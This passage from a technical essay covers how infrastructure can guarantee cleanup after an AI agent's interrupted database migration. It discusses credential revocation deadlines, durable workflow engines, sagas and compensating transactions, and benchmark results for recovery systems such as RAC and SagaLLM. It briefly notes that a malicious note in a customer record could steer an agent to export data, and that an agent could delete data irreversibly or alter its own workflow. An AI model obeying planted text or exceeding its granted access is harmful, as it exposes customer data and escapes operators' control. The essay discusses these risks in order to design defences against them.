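The early revocation is safe because the agent never received `migration-17`. The record stays open until 03:20 in case a delayed copy of the request creates the credential after 01:31. If the gateway had crashed before sending the request, the scheduler would find at 03:20 that the service had never issued the credential and mark the record as expired. The countdown runs from the request because the gateway may never receive the time of issue. The revocation can therefore come slightly early but not late.

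Vault, HashiCorp's program for issuing credentials, follows the same order. To create a user in Amazon's cloud, Vault chooses the user's name, writes it to a log, and only then creates the user and its access key. It deletes the log entry once every step has succeeded. If an entry remains, Vault's published cleanup code passes it to a function that removes the user. The deletion step doesn't work for O1, because O1's record has to stay open until the revocation.

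According to AWS's *DeleteUser*, a program can't delete a user until it has removed the user's access keys, policies and other attached items. Revoking access as the fallback for O1 may therefore take a series of calls, each of which must be safe to repeat. The fallback should delete the access keys first, because they give access to the customer data.

A repeated revocation may also return an error. In *AWS backend*, a post on Vault's mailing list, Andrew (2017) reported that Vault had tried to remove a user and received an error that the user did not exist. Another participant suspected that the software had sent the request twice. Such an error is good evidence at 03:20 that the credential is gone, but much weaker evidence seconds after the request, because new AWS credentials can take 5 to 10 seconds or more to become usable across Amazon's services, according to HashiCorp's documentation.

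The cleanup code can fail too. A HashiCorp release note describes a bug that kept Vault's log from handling partial failures while Vault created keys for another service. The designer should deliberately crash the gateway at each row of the table and check what remains.

None of this works if the service alone chooses the identifier. Trofimov and Novikov examined the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used interface between agents and tools. An MCP tool can declare that repeating a call is safe, but the standard declarations have no place for an idempotency key or for a way to check whether an earlier call succeeded. A newer MCP feature returns a handle for checking on a long-running call, but the reply containing the handle can get lost, just like the reply containing the credential's ID. A designer who needs a key or a caller-chosen name has to check each tool's documentation for one.

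### Messages that arrive without effect or too late

The relay marks a row as sent when the queue accepts the message, but O5 requires a delivery report, so O5's record should stay pending until the report arrives. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for checking AI-generated workflows, likewise treats an outbox row as an intent to act and records the outcome only after observing it. If no report comes, the infrastructure can resend the message with the same key and alert the head of customer service while there is still time to act before 09:00.

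A message can also become wrong while it waits. Suppose the script queues the notice about order 4711 at 03:00, an engineer recovers the order at 07:00, and the relay is down until 08:00. When the relay restarts, it will send the customer a notice that the shop can't find the order, even though the order is back in the database. *Cordon* (2026) uses an outbox for agents' external actions, and its system can cancel a pending entry but can't undo it after release. The engineer's recovery tool could likewise cancel the pending notice in the same transaction that restores the order, if both are in the same database. Otherwise, the relay has to check that the message is still correct just before sending it.

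## Running the agent's task inside a durable workflow engine

When the agent's process dies at 03:10, the gateway's records still allow the credential to be revoked, but half the customer data remains uncopied. A durable workflow engine can resume the crashed program from where it stopped. The engine can also do some of the follow-up, because it runs the code around the agent.

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes programming in which the runtime records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. After a failure, the program runs again, skips completed steps and rebuilds its state from the record. Temporal, Restate, DBOS and Cloudflare Workflows work this way but store the record differently. Temporal keeps an append-only event history, according to *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026), while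 DBOS (2026) describes a design built on PostgreSQL.

### Recorded steps and replay

Abnormal, a company whose agents examine suspicious email, moved those agents to Temporal because retries had become expensive. It had previously sent each agent run as a single Kafka message, so a run that failed near the end started again from the beginning and repeated every model call. Temporal divides a program into a workflow, which decides what happens next, and activities, which do outside work such as calling a model or writing data. After a crash, the workflow code runs again, but when it reaches an activity that has already finished, Temporal returns the recorded result instead of repeating the call.

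Cloudflare's *Build a Durable AI Agent* gives the code for a complete agent loop that runs for up to ten turns. In each turn, one step calls the model, and each tool call in the reply runs in its own step. The engine retries a failed model call up to three times and a failed tool call up to twice. If the program crashes just after the model replies, it resumes at the tool call without paying for the reply again. If a later tool fails, the earlier ones don't run again.

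Suppose the migration runs in such an engine, and its copying tool splits the data into 40 batches with one step for each:

| Time | What happens | What the engine has on record |
|---|---|---|
| 01:30 | The workflow starts a 110-minute timer, requests the credential `migration-17` and opens the firewall port | The timer's end at 03:20 and the results of both requests |
| 01:35 | The model asks for the data, and the tool starts copying | The model's reply |
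| 03:10 | The process dies during batch 21 | Results for batches 1 to 20 |
| 03:11 | The engine starts the code from the top on another machine, and every finished step returns its stored result | Unchanged |
| 03:11 | Batch 21 runs again | Unchanged until the batch finishes |
| 03:20 | The timer ends, and the workflow stops the agent, revokes the credential and closes the port | Results for 21 batches, the revocation and the closure |

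Some rows of batch 21 may have reached the new database before the crash, so the copying step must be safe to repeat. One way to make it safe is to write each row under its original ID, overwriting any row already there.

The engine saves completed work, but a copy that takes three hours still needs either a longer deadline for O1 and O2 or a second credential with its own obligation.

The engine stores each step's return value in its history, so if the first step returned the administrator password, the history would contain it. The step should return only the credential's name, and the gateway should keep the password.

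### Why workflow code must be deterministic

Replay works only if the code requests the same steps in the same order as before. Jiang, Pan and Wu (2026) explain in *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* that Temporal, DBOS and Restate match a recorded call by its position in the sequence, and that a replay engine does not compare the call's inputs.

Suppose the workflow copies the largest table first if the time is before 03:00, and the smallest table first otherwise. At 01:35 the code starts with the largest table. During the replay at 03:11 it would start with the smallest, and the engine could return the recorded result for the largest. The workflow would then treat a table as copied when it wasn't. To prevent this, the developer reads the clock in a recorded step, so the replay gets 01:35 again. Random numbers and data from the network must also be obtained in recorded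 steps.

Model calls also have to be steps, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently the second time. Once the engine has recorded a reply, every replay uses it, so the code around the model can be deterministic even though the model isn't.

### Timers that survive a restart

An ordinary program keeps its timers in memory. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* lists running timers and open network requests among the things a restart destroys. Scheduled tasks survive because the platform stores them in a database and wakes the agent when they are due. The agent doesn't have to keep running in the meantime, so a workflow can wait days for a person's approval while using few computing resources.

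A durable timer also has to preserve the time remaining through a restart, as van Dongen (2026) points out in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* on Restate's blog. In the trace, the engine has stored 03:20 as the timer's end, so nine minutes remain after the restart at 03:11. A program that instead began a new 110-minute sleep would wake at 05:01, an hour and a half after O1's deadline.

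Timers don't fire while the engine is down. If it stops at 03:15 and returns at 04:00, a revocation due at 03:30 is half an hour late. Van Dongen warns that an engine relying on one database in one region has a single point of failure, and recommends running several copies that can take over from one another. Even then, recovery depends on infrastructure that one operator runs and that can fail, as *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* notes.

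### Where to put the obligation

A designer could run the agent in a durable workflow engine and give the agent a tool called `revoke_credential`. Once the agent had called the tool, the revocation would survive a crash. But the agent would still choose whether to call it. If it never did, the engine would have no revocation step to run and would record the task as complete while the credential was still valid.

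The designer can remove that choice by putting the follow-up in the workflow code that encloses the agent loop:

```
workflow migrate(job):
  try:
    within 110 minutes:                        # durable timer
      step issue_credential(job.credential)    # "migration-17"
      step open_port(job.port_rule)
      run agent_loop(job)
  finally:
    in parallel, retrying until confirmed:
      step revoke_credential(job.credential)   # O1
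      step close_port(job.port_rule)           # O2
```

The code under `finally` runs whether the agent loop succeeds, fails with an error, runs out of time or receives a cancellation. Temporal's *Cancellation* describes running a cleanup activity after a cancellation as common practice. After a crash, the engine first replays the workflow, which then continues and runs the `finally` code only when the loop ends in one of those four ways.

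The `try` block starts before the workflow requests the credential, so the cleanup can revoke `migration-17` even if the service's reply never arrives. The two cleanup steps run in parallel so that an unresponsive credential service doesn't keep the port open.

The agent can still revoke the credential early through a tool, in which case the cleanup harmlessly revokes it again. But the agent must not be able to change the workflow code or obtain credentials that the workflow has no record of.

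The time limit is in the workflow code so that the cleanup runs when the limit expires. Engines may also offer a limit on the whole workflow, but a designer who uses that instead should check whether the cleanup still runs.

### Are an agent framework's checkpoints enough?

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the agent's state after each stage of its work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them favourably. An agent can resume from its last checkpoint after a crash, or pause for days until a person answers. Developers can also inspect an earlier state and try a different path from it.

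Companies that sell durable engines argue that production agents need more than a framework that saves checkpoints. Their arguments are worth considering, although they have a commercial interest in making them, because a framework that did the whole job would compete with their products. Van Dongen describes a tool that calls a service, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process crashes after the email, a framework that saves checkpoints only before and after the tool will run the tool again from the start, repeating the service call and the email. A checkpoint library also runs inside the agent's process and stops when it crashes, so something else has to detect the crash and restart the agent.

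The best evidence from someone outside these companies comes from Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, who tested five frameworks by interrupting and resuming small programs that contained no language model. The results differed widely:

- LangGraph recorded a finished task, but ran the task again after Khan killed the process, contrary to its documentation. It did not repeat finished work when it resumed after a planned pause for human approval.
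- CrewAI's checkpoint feature also repeated finished work, although its documentation promises otherwise. The restored state looked correct, so only a separate log of outside effects revealed the duplicate.
- pydantic-graph refused to resume after a crash in the middle of a stage.
- LlamaIndex Workflows avoided duplicates in one mode. In another it repeated earlier work, as its documentation warns.
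- AutoGen did not repeat effects when Khan restored its saved state, but the saving itself is left to the developer.

Khan also had several processes resume the same LangGraph approval at once. When 16 processes started together, the approved action happened 16 times in every repetition, so a payment approved once would have been made 16 times.

These results support the vendors' complaint about frameworks, but they don't show that durable engines do better, because Khan didn't test any. The paper is a single-author preprint that also presents a repair tool, and Khan had not yet released the test code.

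Part of the disagreement is about terminology. In TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, the technology chief of Diagrid, another vendor, criticises agent frameworks but defines durable execution as saving a checkpoint at each meaningful step. Some developers also build durability into the agent software itself. Earendil's *Pi Durable* (2026) presents an experimental package that does this for long-running agents.

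For the migration, having something outside the agent's process to restart the work and perform the follow-up matters more than what the system is called. Checkpoints alone won't do either. A company that already uses them can add a supervisor to restart the agent and leave O1 and O2 to a separate scheduler. A durable engine is more useful when the task itself is long or expensive to repeat.

### A step that ran but left no record

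Like the gateway, a workflow engine records an effect after it occurs. If the worker, the process that runs the steps, dies before the effect is recorded, the engine will run the step again. Khan produced this failure in a framework by killing a process after an effect had occurred but before the framework had recorded it. The effect happened again in every repetition of the experiment.

Steps that change something outside the engine therefore still need an idempotency key or some other protection against duplicates. Repeating a model call costs money and may produce a different answer, but no tool has acted on the lost answer.

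### Code that changes while the task is running

A workflow may run for days, and developers may update its code in the meantime. Restate's *Solving durable execution’s immutability problem* gives the example of adding a discount check to a program that handles requests. If a request has already passed the point where the check was added, replay will reach the new check, but the record will have no matching entry. The request may then fail or behave unpredictably.

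Some changes cause no error. In an example from Restate's *dealing with versioning in long running agents*, a fraud tool scores a transaction 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. A developer then changes the scale to 0 to 100. When the agent resumes, the model's input contains the old score and the new description, so the model treats 8 as almost no risk and lets the transaction through.

Restate pins each run to the version of the code it started with. This keeps the record and the code consistent, but it also means that deploying a fix, say for code that closes the wrong firewall port, won't help runs already under way. Earendil's *Living with Code Changes* describes an engine that instead resumes old tasks on new code. A completed step always returns its stored value, so a developer who changes that step must either give it a new name or write code that translates the old value.

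The problem is worse when the agent writes the workflow code itself. Suppose its script leaves the phone numbers out of batch 12, and then a later step fails. The agent fixes both the failed step and the code for batch 12. The engine already has a result for batch 12, so it returns "done" without copying the phone numbers. Temporal and similar engines let a developer mark a change as compatible, but Jiang and colleagues point out that the engine can't check whether it is.

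One proposal is to store a fingerprint of each call's inputs and stop the run if a finished call now has different inputs. A separate check rejects some unsafe rewrites before they start. In tests on scripts that generate images, 22 accepted repairs reused 258 finished calls without repeating any. A job with six parallel image calls needed seven paid calls instead of twelve. There was no saving when the failure came at the end of a simple sequence, because an ordinary engine would not repeat the earlier calls either.

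### Retrying a wrong decision

Replay also preserves bad decisions. If the model calls the tool to copy a table named `clients` when the table is named `customers`, the call will fail every time. An engine with unlimited retries will keep repeating the call, and restarting the workflow will replay the same recorded decision.

The workflow therefore needs to distinguish temporary failures from permanent ones. Abnormal retries temporary errors from a model provider, but may withhold an agent's result if a service that supplies essential evidence fails. In the migration, the workflow should return the error about `clients` to the model after one or two attempts, so that the model can choose again. The 110-minute timer limits the damage if the model keeps choosing badly. The cleanup steps have no such timer, so the workflow should keep retrying them and alert an engineer after a few failures.

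Sometimes the agent made the wrong decision much earlier. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint. It restores the agent's context and the files or other state that it controls, and adds a note about what the agent learned from the failed attempt. The agent can then try a different approach. This could help if the agent converted the order history incorrectly inside a sandbox, but restoring a checkpoint can't recall an email that has reached a customer.

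### Termination that skips the cleanup

An operator can usually stop a workflow by cancelling or terminating it. Temporal compares cancellation to asking a process to shut down, which gives the workflow code a chance to clean up. Termination is like killing the process, so none of the workflow's cleanup code runs.

If an operator terminates the migration at 02:00, the credential stays valid, the port stays open, and the copying may continue. According to a reply in the Temporal forum thread *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*, the server doesn't notify the workers, so activities already running carry on.

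Operators should therefore cancel first, but cancellation doesn't always work. According to a reply in another thread, *Terminate workflow if cancelation failed*, a workflow stuck on a determinism error can't process a cancellation, so the operator can only terminate it. An incompatible code update can cause this error and so prevent the cleanup from running, because termination skips it.

One solution is to run the follow-up separately after every termination. A developer in *How to terminate or cancel a unlimited-retry workflow elegantly* considers this for a business database that must be updated after a workflow stops. But the script that terminates the workflow can crash before the follow-up, and an operator in a hurry may bypass the script.

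For O1, a small independent workflow is safer:

```
workflow end_credential(name, revoke_at):
  wait until revoke_at, or until the migration ends
  step revoke_credential(name), retrying until confirmed
```

The gateway starts this workflow before it requests the credential. If someone terminates the migration, `end_credential` still runs. Its code is so short that developers will rarely need to change it, so a determinism error is unlikely. The designer should add a similar workflow for O2, and test that terminating the migration doesn't terminate either workflow.

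### When the task finishes but the outcome is wrong

Prakash warns that "durable is not the same as correct". The article's example is an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It gets quotes, waits for a manager to approve the price, places the order and tracks it until the goods arrive. Meanwhile the supplier may raise the price, ask a question or not answer. The engine can preserve the manager's approval through any number of crashes, but the approval may be for a price that the supplier no longer offers.

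The same problem affects O4. Suppose a step at 01:40 checks that the old database is intact, and the agent then deletes the order history. If the workflow uses the recorded result at 06:00, it will reopen the shop on a damaged database. The workflow needs to run a new check at 06:00, under a new step name so that the engine doesn't return the old result.

Prakash also lists outcomes that the agent doesn't see, the difference between what the agent stores and what the model sees, and text that steers the agent. Durable execution can make such steering harder to correct. If a malicious note in a customer record leads the model to export data, the engine records that decision and will carry it out after a crash like any other.

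### Use in 2026

Businesses already use durable engines widely, though most of the usage figures come from vendors. In September 2026, Temporal reported more than 4,300 paying customers, 1.9 trillion billable actions in August, and a 60-fold increase in OpenAI's use in under a year. These totals include ordinary software such as payment systems. DBOS claims hundreds of customers and billions of workflows a month. In November, Temporal announced a limited preview of its cloud service on Microsoft Azure, with integrations for Microsoft's agent tools.

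Companies adopt these engines mainly to avoid losing track of long jobs. Golbaz, in *Building Reliable Production AI with Durable Workflows*, illustrates the problem at Salesforce with a worker that restarts halfway through generating text for 10,000 records. Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026), a survey of 554 engineers and managers who use agents, found that difficulty tracking state was the main obstacle to using agents more, though Temporal has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells a way to track state.

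The most detailed production figures come from Abnormal, a Temporal customer. Its *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* covers 29 September to 28 October 2026, when its email agents ran on Temporal. Over a two-month period, the system reused finished investigations for about 1.04 million duplicate requests. Two of the company's agents handled 2.1 and 3.5 times as many runs per hour as they had under Kafka, but Abnormal cautions that this compares volume, not efficiency.

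These figures show that durable engines can run agents at scale. None of the companies reports how often cleanup code ran after an error, a cancellation or a termination, so a designer who relies on an engine for O1 will have to measure that.

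## Undoing a half-finished task with compensating transactions

A durable workflow engine helps when the task can still succeed. Suppose that at 02:50 the agent finds that the new database cannot store part of the order history. Restarting the workflow would produce the same error. The credential is still valid, the port is open, the shop is closed, four machines are running, and the new database holds a partial copy. Something has to restore the shop so that it can trade in the morning.

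### What a saga guarantees

One large database transaction would undo itself after a failure, but it couldn't include the firewall or the cloud provider, and it might tie up the customer database for hours. To stop such long transactions from delaying shorter ones, *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes that the programmer write the long task as a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, so that other work can run between them. The database system guarantees that either all the transactions complete or compensating transactions amend the partial result. A compensating transaction reverses or offsets the effect of an earlier committed step, as a refund does for a payment.

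*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) represents a saga as steps T1, …, Tn with compensations C1, …, Cn. If step Tj fails, the system runs the compensations for the earlier steps in reverse order, ending with C1. The order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, if the infrastructure reaches the partial copy through the firewall port, it has to delete the copy before it closes the port.

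This scheme does not compensate the failed transaction, Tj, because a failed database transaction leaves no changes. A tool call can fail after changing something, so the infrastructure should also compensate the failed step unless it can confirm that the step changed nothing.

Undoing completed steps is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the system keeps the completed steps and continues from the point of failure, as a workflow engine does through replay. Forward recovery saves work after a temporary fault, but it can't help if the new database will never accept the data.

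A compensating transaction doesn't erase what happened in the meantime. If somebody read customer records through an open port at 02:00, closing the port at 03:00 does not undo that disclosure.

### Compensatable, pivot and retriable steps

Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), in *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, used both kinds of recovery in a model whose steps may be compensatable or retriable. Schuldt, Alonso and colleagues (2002), in *Atomicity and Isolation for Transactional Processes*, draw on that work to define three properties of a step:

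- A step is compensatable if another step undoes its effects. Formally, running the step and then its compensation must leave the results of all other steps the same as if neither had run.
- A step is a pivot if it has no compensation.
- A step is retriable if it is certain to succeed after a finite number of attempts.

Once a pivot has succeeded, the process has to go forward. If a later step fails, the system must retry it or take another path that is sure to complete. A process can therefore always finish if every step before the pivot is compensatable and every step after it is retriable or has such an alternative path. This holds only if every compensation eventually succeeds, which Schuldt and colleagues assume.

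The migration can meet the condition if the designer arranges it like this:

| Step | Type | What the infrastructure does if a later step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Issue the credential | Compensatable | Revoke it |
| Open the port | Compensatable | Close it |
| Start maintenance mode | Compensatable | Check the old database and reopen the shop |
| Rent four machines | Compensatable | Stop them and keep their disks |
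| Copy the data | Compensatable while the old database is intact | Delete the copy |
| Switch traffic | Pivot | Go forward |
| End maintenance mode | Retriable | Go forward |
| Stop the machines, close the port, revoke the credential | Retriable | Go forward |

Suppose the warehouse and the payment provider hold their updates during maintenance and send them as soon as traffic reaches the new database. Switching back would then lose those updates, which makes the switch a pivot. If the shop had a program to copy the updates back to the old database, the switch would be compensatable.

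Schuldt and colleagues show how to prepare for a pivot in a process that sells encrypted digital goods. Once a customer has the key to the goods, nobody can take it back, so the payment must go through. The bank checks the payment details and sets the money aside before the coordinator delivers the key. Similarly, before the migration's switch, the infrastructure should compare every table and place a test order on the new database, so that the shop is unlikely to find out afterwards that it cannot reopen.

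An agent can also create a pivot by accident. If it deletes the order history from the old database at 02:30, the shop can no longer go back, even though nobody has checked the new database. The gateway should either refuse such deletions until after the switch or take a snapshot first, because reversing a deletion requires a saved copy of the data.

O1 to O4 are due whether the migration succeeds or fails, so their records and deadlines stay in force. The saga adds the removal of the copy and sets the order in which everything happens, which need not be the exact reverse of the original steps. Reopening the shop depends only on the old database, so customers don't have to wait while the infrastructure deletes the copy.

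### Choosing the direction

The infrastructure's recovery manager reads the log of completed steps and runs the compensations. It needs a rule for when to stop trying to finish the migration. The designer has already set 05:00 as the time the migration counts as failed. Until then, the recovery manager can retry after a temporary error. After a permanent error, or at 05:00, it undoes the work, which leaves up to an hour before the shop is due to open. If traffic has already switched, it can only continue the migration.

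The agent might switch traffic just as the recovery manager begins to delete the new database. In the process for selling digital goods, the coordinator avoids a similar conflict by writing a legally binding log entry once all the keys have arrived in time, after which it can't simply discard them. The gateway could likewise record the migration's direction in one database row, setting it to "switching" or "undoing" before either action begins. It would then refuse whichever action came second.

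Other programs may rely on a step that the recovery manager later undoes. Schuldt and colleagues describe a factory in which the design process writes a parts list and the production process reads it. If the product then fails a test, the design process withdraws the list, but the factory may already have made the parts. Production therefore has to wait until the test succeeds. In the migration, any program that emails customers should not use the new database until traffic has switched.

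### Why the recovery manager needs its own credential

Undoing the steps in reverse order would revoke the agent's credential last, because granting it was the first step. But O1's own timer revokes the credential at 03:20. Suppose the recovery manager starts at 02:50 and needs an hour to restore the order history from a snapshot. If it uses the agent's credential, it will lose access halfway through. Misbehavior by the agent is also a likely reason for a rollback, and a security officer may already have revoked the credential because of it.

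The recovery manager therefore needs a credential that the agent's obligations don't affect. It can be much narrower than the agent's credential. It has to permit deleting the copy, restoring the snapshot, ending maintenance mode, stopping the rented machines, removing one firewall rule and revoking the agent's credential, but it doesn't have to permit reading customer records. The recovery manager also needs its own network route to the new database, because O2's timer will also close the port at 03:20.

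### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, built a recovery manager for language-model agents. RAC attaches to an existing agent framework, LangGraph in the prototype, without changes to the agent's code. It handles each tool call as follows:

1. Intercept and log. An interceptor writes the call and its parameters to a persistent log as "pending", then runs the tool. If the tool succeeds, the interceptor stores the result and marks the call as completed. If the tool reports an error, the interceptor marks the call as failed and passes it to the recovery manager.
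2. Retry. If error codes or a language model suggest that the fault is temporary, the recovery manager tries again, with pauses between attempts.
3. Find an alternative. If retrying fails, a language model proposes another tool call that could do the job, and RAC runs it.
4. Roll back. If that fails too, the recovery manager works out from the log which calls depended on which, and compensates all of them, starting with the most recent.

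RAC then adds a summary to the agent's context. In one example, an agent is changing a customer's flight and hotel and will then charge a fee. If the hotel change fails permanently, RAC restores the original flight, and the agent can see from the summary that it shouldn't charge the fee.

To compensate a call, RAC needs a second tool and the right inputs. For a flight booking, these are the cancellation tool and the confirmation number. A developer can register them in the agent framework, or the tool's author can name the compensating tool in its MCP description. If neither has done so, a language model chooses the compensating tool.

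Perera and colleagues call their recovery manager deterministic, but it is deterministic only if people supply the compensations and their inputs. Even then, a model may judge whether an error is temporary and propose alternatives. In the migration, an alternative could make matters worse: if the rental tool failed, a model might rent a machine through another account, where the recovery manager has no permission to shut the machine down. A designer who wants predictable recovery should register every compensation and limit the alternatives to an approved list.

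RAC's published rollback procedure takes completed actions as its input. If the provider started a machine but its reply was lost, the log would show a failed call, and the rollback might leave the machine running. A safer recovery manager would also check pending and failed calls for effects to undo.

The paper doesn't specify whose credential the recovery manager uses. The interceptors run inside the agent framework, so they would probably stop when the agent crashed, as a checkpoint library would. A separate program would then have to start the rollback from the log. Perera and colleagues suggest running the recovery manager as a separate service for agents written in other programming languages, an arrangement that would also suit the migration.

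RAC always rolls back everything, so after a problem with the order history, the shop would also lose the customer tables that had copied correctly. By contrast, the factory's design process withdraws the parts list after a failed test but keeps the engineering drawing for later use. Perera and colleagues argue that a partial rollback is unlikely to help once retries and alternatives have failed, though they consider it a good subject for future research.

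### Letting a model plan the recovery

SagaLLM gives a language model much more of the work. According to Perera and colleagues, a model plans the whole task, a person checks the plan, and a model turns it into code that includes a compensation for each operation. If something unexpected happens, the model plans again.

The advantage is that recovery can be selective. Chang and Geng keep a graph of which operations depend on which, and under what conditions. In their wedding-planning example, a traffic alert disrupts one person's journey, and the graph shows which of that person's errands need a new plan. For the migration, such a graph could show that the customer tables don't depend on the order history and can stay.

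However, a fixed recovery manager could use the same graph, so selective recovery doesn't require a model to choose the compensations. With SagaLLM, the model can choose the wrong compensation, or the right one with the wrong machine's ID. The plan is also most likely to need revision after an unforeseen failure, when the model has the least information to guide it.

### Holding effects back until validation

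*Cordon* reduces the number of effects that need undoing by treating the agent's whole task as one transaction. The agent's changes to files go into a separate copy, called shadow state, which the agent can see but other programs cannot. Messages and other outside actions wait in the outbox. At the end, the system checks the changes and messages together. If they pass, it applies the changes and releases the messages; otherwise, it discards everything.

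In a test of 15 rollbacks across five scripted failures, the system took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to roll back, and the task could continue correctly every time. Git's restore command never allowed the task to continue, because it left new files behind. Resetting Git and deleting the extra files worked in 12 of the 15 trials, and failed where the agent had changed file permissions. In a separate test of 45 workflows that the researchers themselves built to be risky, *Cordon* blocked the harmful effect every time, while simulations of existing defences blocked it 14 times.

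Holding an effect back works only if the agent doesn't need the result to continue. An email to customers can wait until the end of the migration, but the credential can't, because the agent uses it to copy the data. The four machines can't wait either. The method also works only for tools whose effects the system can detect.

In the migration, the new database is already something like shadow state, since it affects no customers until traffic switches. Checking its tables just before the switch therefore serves the same purpose as Cordon's final validation, and ordinary compensating transactions can undo the agent's other steps.

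*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) generalises the idea by defining an agentic transaction as a bounded piece of an agent's work that commits only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back or compensates for its intermediate effects. The paper limits this guarantee of atomicity to "recoverable effects", so an agentic transaction can still contain a pivot. In the paper's own system, whether a result is accepted depends partly on a language model's confidence and its review of its own work. For the migration, comparing the tables is a better basis for switching traffic.

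### How RAC performed in tests

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain LangGraph agent, the same agent given instructions and examples on how to recover, and SagaLLM. They used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran each task three times.

The first set of tasks came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. An agent succeeds there if it completes the task or if it hands the customer to a human without leaving unwanted changes behind. The results for the telecom tasks show how much this definition matters:

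| | Success | Full completion | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 45% | 1% | 49,000 |
| SagaLLM | 100% | 2% | 100,000 |
| RAC | 99% | 99% | 176,000 |

SagaLLM and RAC were almost equally good at not leaving tasks half-finished, but SagaLLM almost always managed this by handing the customer over, while RAC completed the task. Compensation may not explain this difference, because Perera and colleagues think RAC's recovery prompts caused it.

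Three further tasks are closer to the migration, because the agent's instructions didn't list the possible failures:

- P12 requires scheduling jobs on three machines that break down temporarily, so retrying is enough.
- P13 makes the breakdowns permanent, so the system has to give up without leaving anything behind.
- P14 requires booking flights for three people one at a time. The third booking always fails, and the system must cancel the first two.

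The researchers then repeated these tasks with GPT-5.4, a stronger model at the time. Each cell gives the number of successes in three runs, first with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4:

| | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P12 | 0, then 0 | 3, then 3 | 1, then 1 | 3, then 3 |
| P13 | 0, then 3 | 0, then 3 | 2, then 0 | 3, then 3 |
| P14 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 2, then 0 |

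P12 provides little support for a separate recovery manager, because instructions in the prompt worked just as well. On P13, even the plain agent was reliable with the stronger model. P14 is the real test of compensation because it requires undoing steps that had succeeded. With GPT-5.4, every method failed it every time.

Perera and colleagues suggest that hallucinations explain why some results got worse with GPT-5.4. Hallucinations should have little effect on a deterministic rollback, but by default RAC let the model choose the compensations and their inputs. The researchers also tested a version in which people specified the compensations, but they report no result for it on P14. That result would show whether RAC's bookkeeping or the model's choices caused the failures.

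Three runs are too few to rank the systems on P14. A method that succeeds half the time will score one out of three in 37.5% of experiments and two out of three just as often, so the gap between SagaLLM and RAC with Gemini could easily be chance. The reporting is also inconsistent on P6, an earlier scheduling task, where RAC has three successes in one table and one in another.

The comparison with SagaLLM needs particular caution because the RAC team were testing their own system. They couldn't get the published SagaLLM code to run and received no reply from its developers, so they repaired it themselves, following the published description, and released the repaired code. They also designed the three added tasks and wrote the tools for them.

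The tests do show that repeated planning can be wasteful. In one run of P13 without limits, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of planning, used 5 million tokens and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it gave up. But on P14, RAC used about twice as many tokens as SagaLLM, despite the paper's general claim that RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better on complex problems.

### Tools with no known compensation

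If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a print command. No "unprint" command exists, and raising an error every time would interfere with normal work. They acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification.

For the migration, it is dangerous to assume that an action without a compensation has no effect, because an email to customers has an effect and no compensation. The same default applies when the model fails to find a compensation that exists. If it overlooks the tool for stopping machines, the rollback will skip the four rentals and can still finish without an error.

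Microsoft's *Tutorial 11 — Saga Orchestration* describes the opposite default in a package for coordinating agents. During a rollback, a completed step with no undo operation immediately counts as a failed compensation, and the saga goes to a person. The tutorial therefore recommends putting irreversible steps, such as notifications, last. The default is practical because developers list the saga's steps by hand and can leave out calls that only read data. An agent that chooses its own calls may read hundreds of files, and each read would count as a failed compensation.

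The designer can avoid both problems by giving every tool one of three labels: read-only, compensatable with a named tool, or irreversible. The gateway should refuse calls to unlabeled tools. It can let read-only calls through and hold irreversible ones until traffic has switched, unless a person approves them sooner. The rollback report should list any irreversible call that has already happened, so that nobody assumes everything was undone. A command shell fits none of the labels, which is another reason to replace it with narrower tools.

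### When a compensation fails

This approach assumes that every compensation eventually succeeds, and the designer has to make that true as far as possible. A separate credential and network route remove two causes of failure. Reserving resources in advance removes another, just as the bank sets the customer's money aside. The old database should keep running, with its storage intact, until the shop has traded on the new one for a while. Each compensation must also be safe to repeat, because the recovery manager can crash too.

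Some compensations will still fail. RAC stops at the first failure and sends the user a report. This is a poor choice for the migration because the compensations run in reverse order. If deleting the partial copy fails, the recovery manager never gets to the port or the credential, which are the most dangerous things to leave behind. The separate timers for O1 and O2 would still deal with them at 03:20, but if the rollback began at 02:50, both would have been exposed for half an hour.

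Microsoft's software instead tries to undo every completed step and returns a list of those it couldn't. This is better for independent steps, but it can cause harm when one compensation relies on another. For example, if the check of the old database fails, the recovery manager must not reopen the shop. The recovery manager should continue with every compensation that doesn't depend on the failed one, and retry the failed one a set number of times before passing it to a person.

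Microsoft's package marks a saga as "completed" if all its steps succeeded or if all its compensations did. A monitor that read only this status would treat a fully reversed migration as a success and would never open the record for O6, so nobody would have to explain why the shop was still on its old database.

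## Firing a fallback when the agent goes silent

The recovery manager abandons the migration at 05:00. If the agent's process died at 03:10 and nothing restarted it, the rented machines will have run idle for nearly two hours by then. The infrastructure could act much sooner if it detected that the agent had stopped.

The infrastructure can detect that an agent has gone silent by using a heartbeat or a lease. A heartbeat is a periodic signal that the agent is still working. A lease is a right or registration that ends at a set time unless the holder renews it. With either one, the designer decides how long a silence to tolerate and registers a fallback action to run if the silence lasts longer.

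### How a lease works

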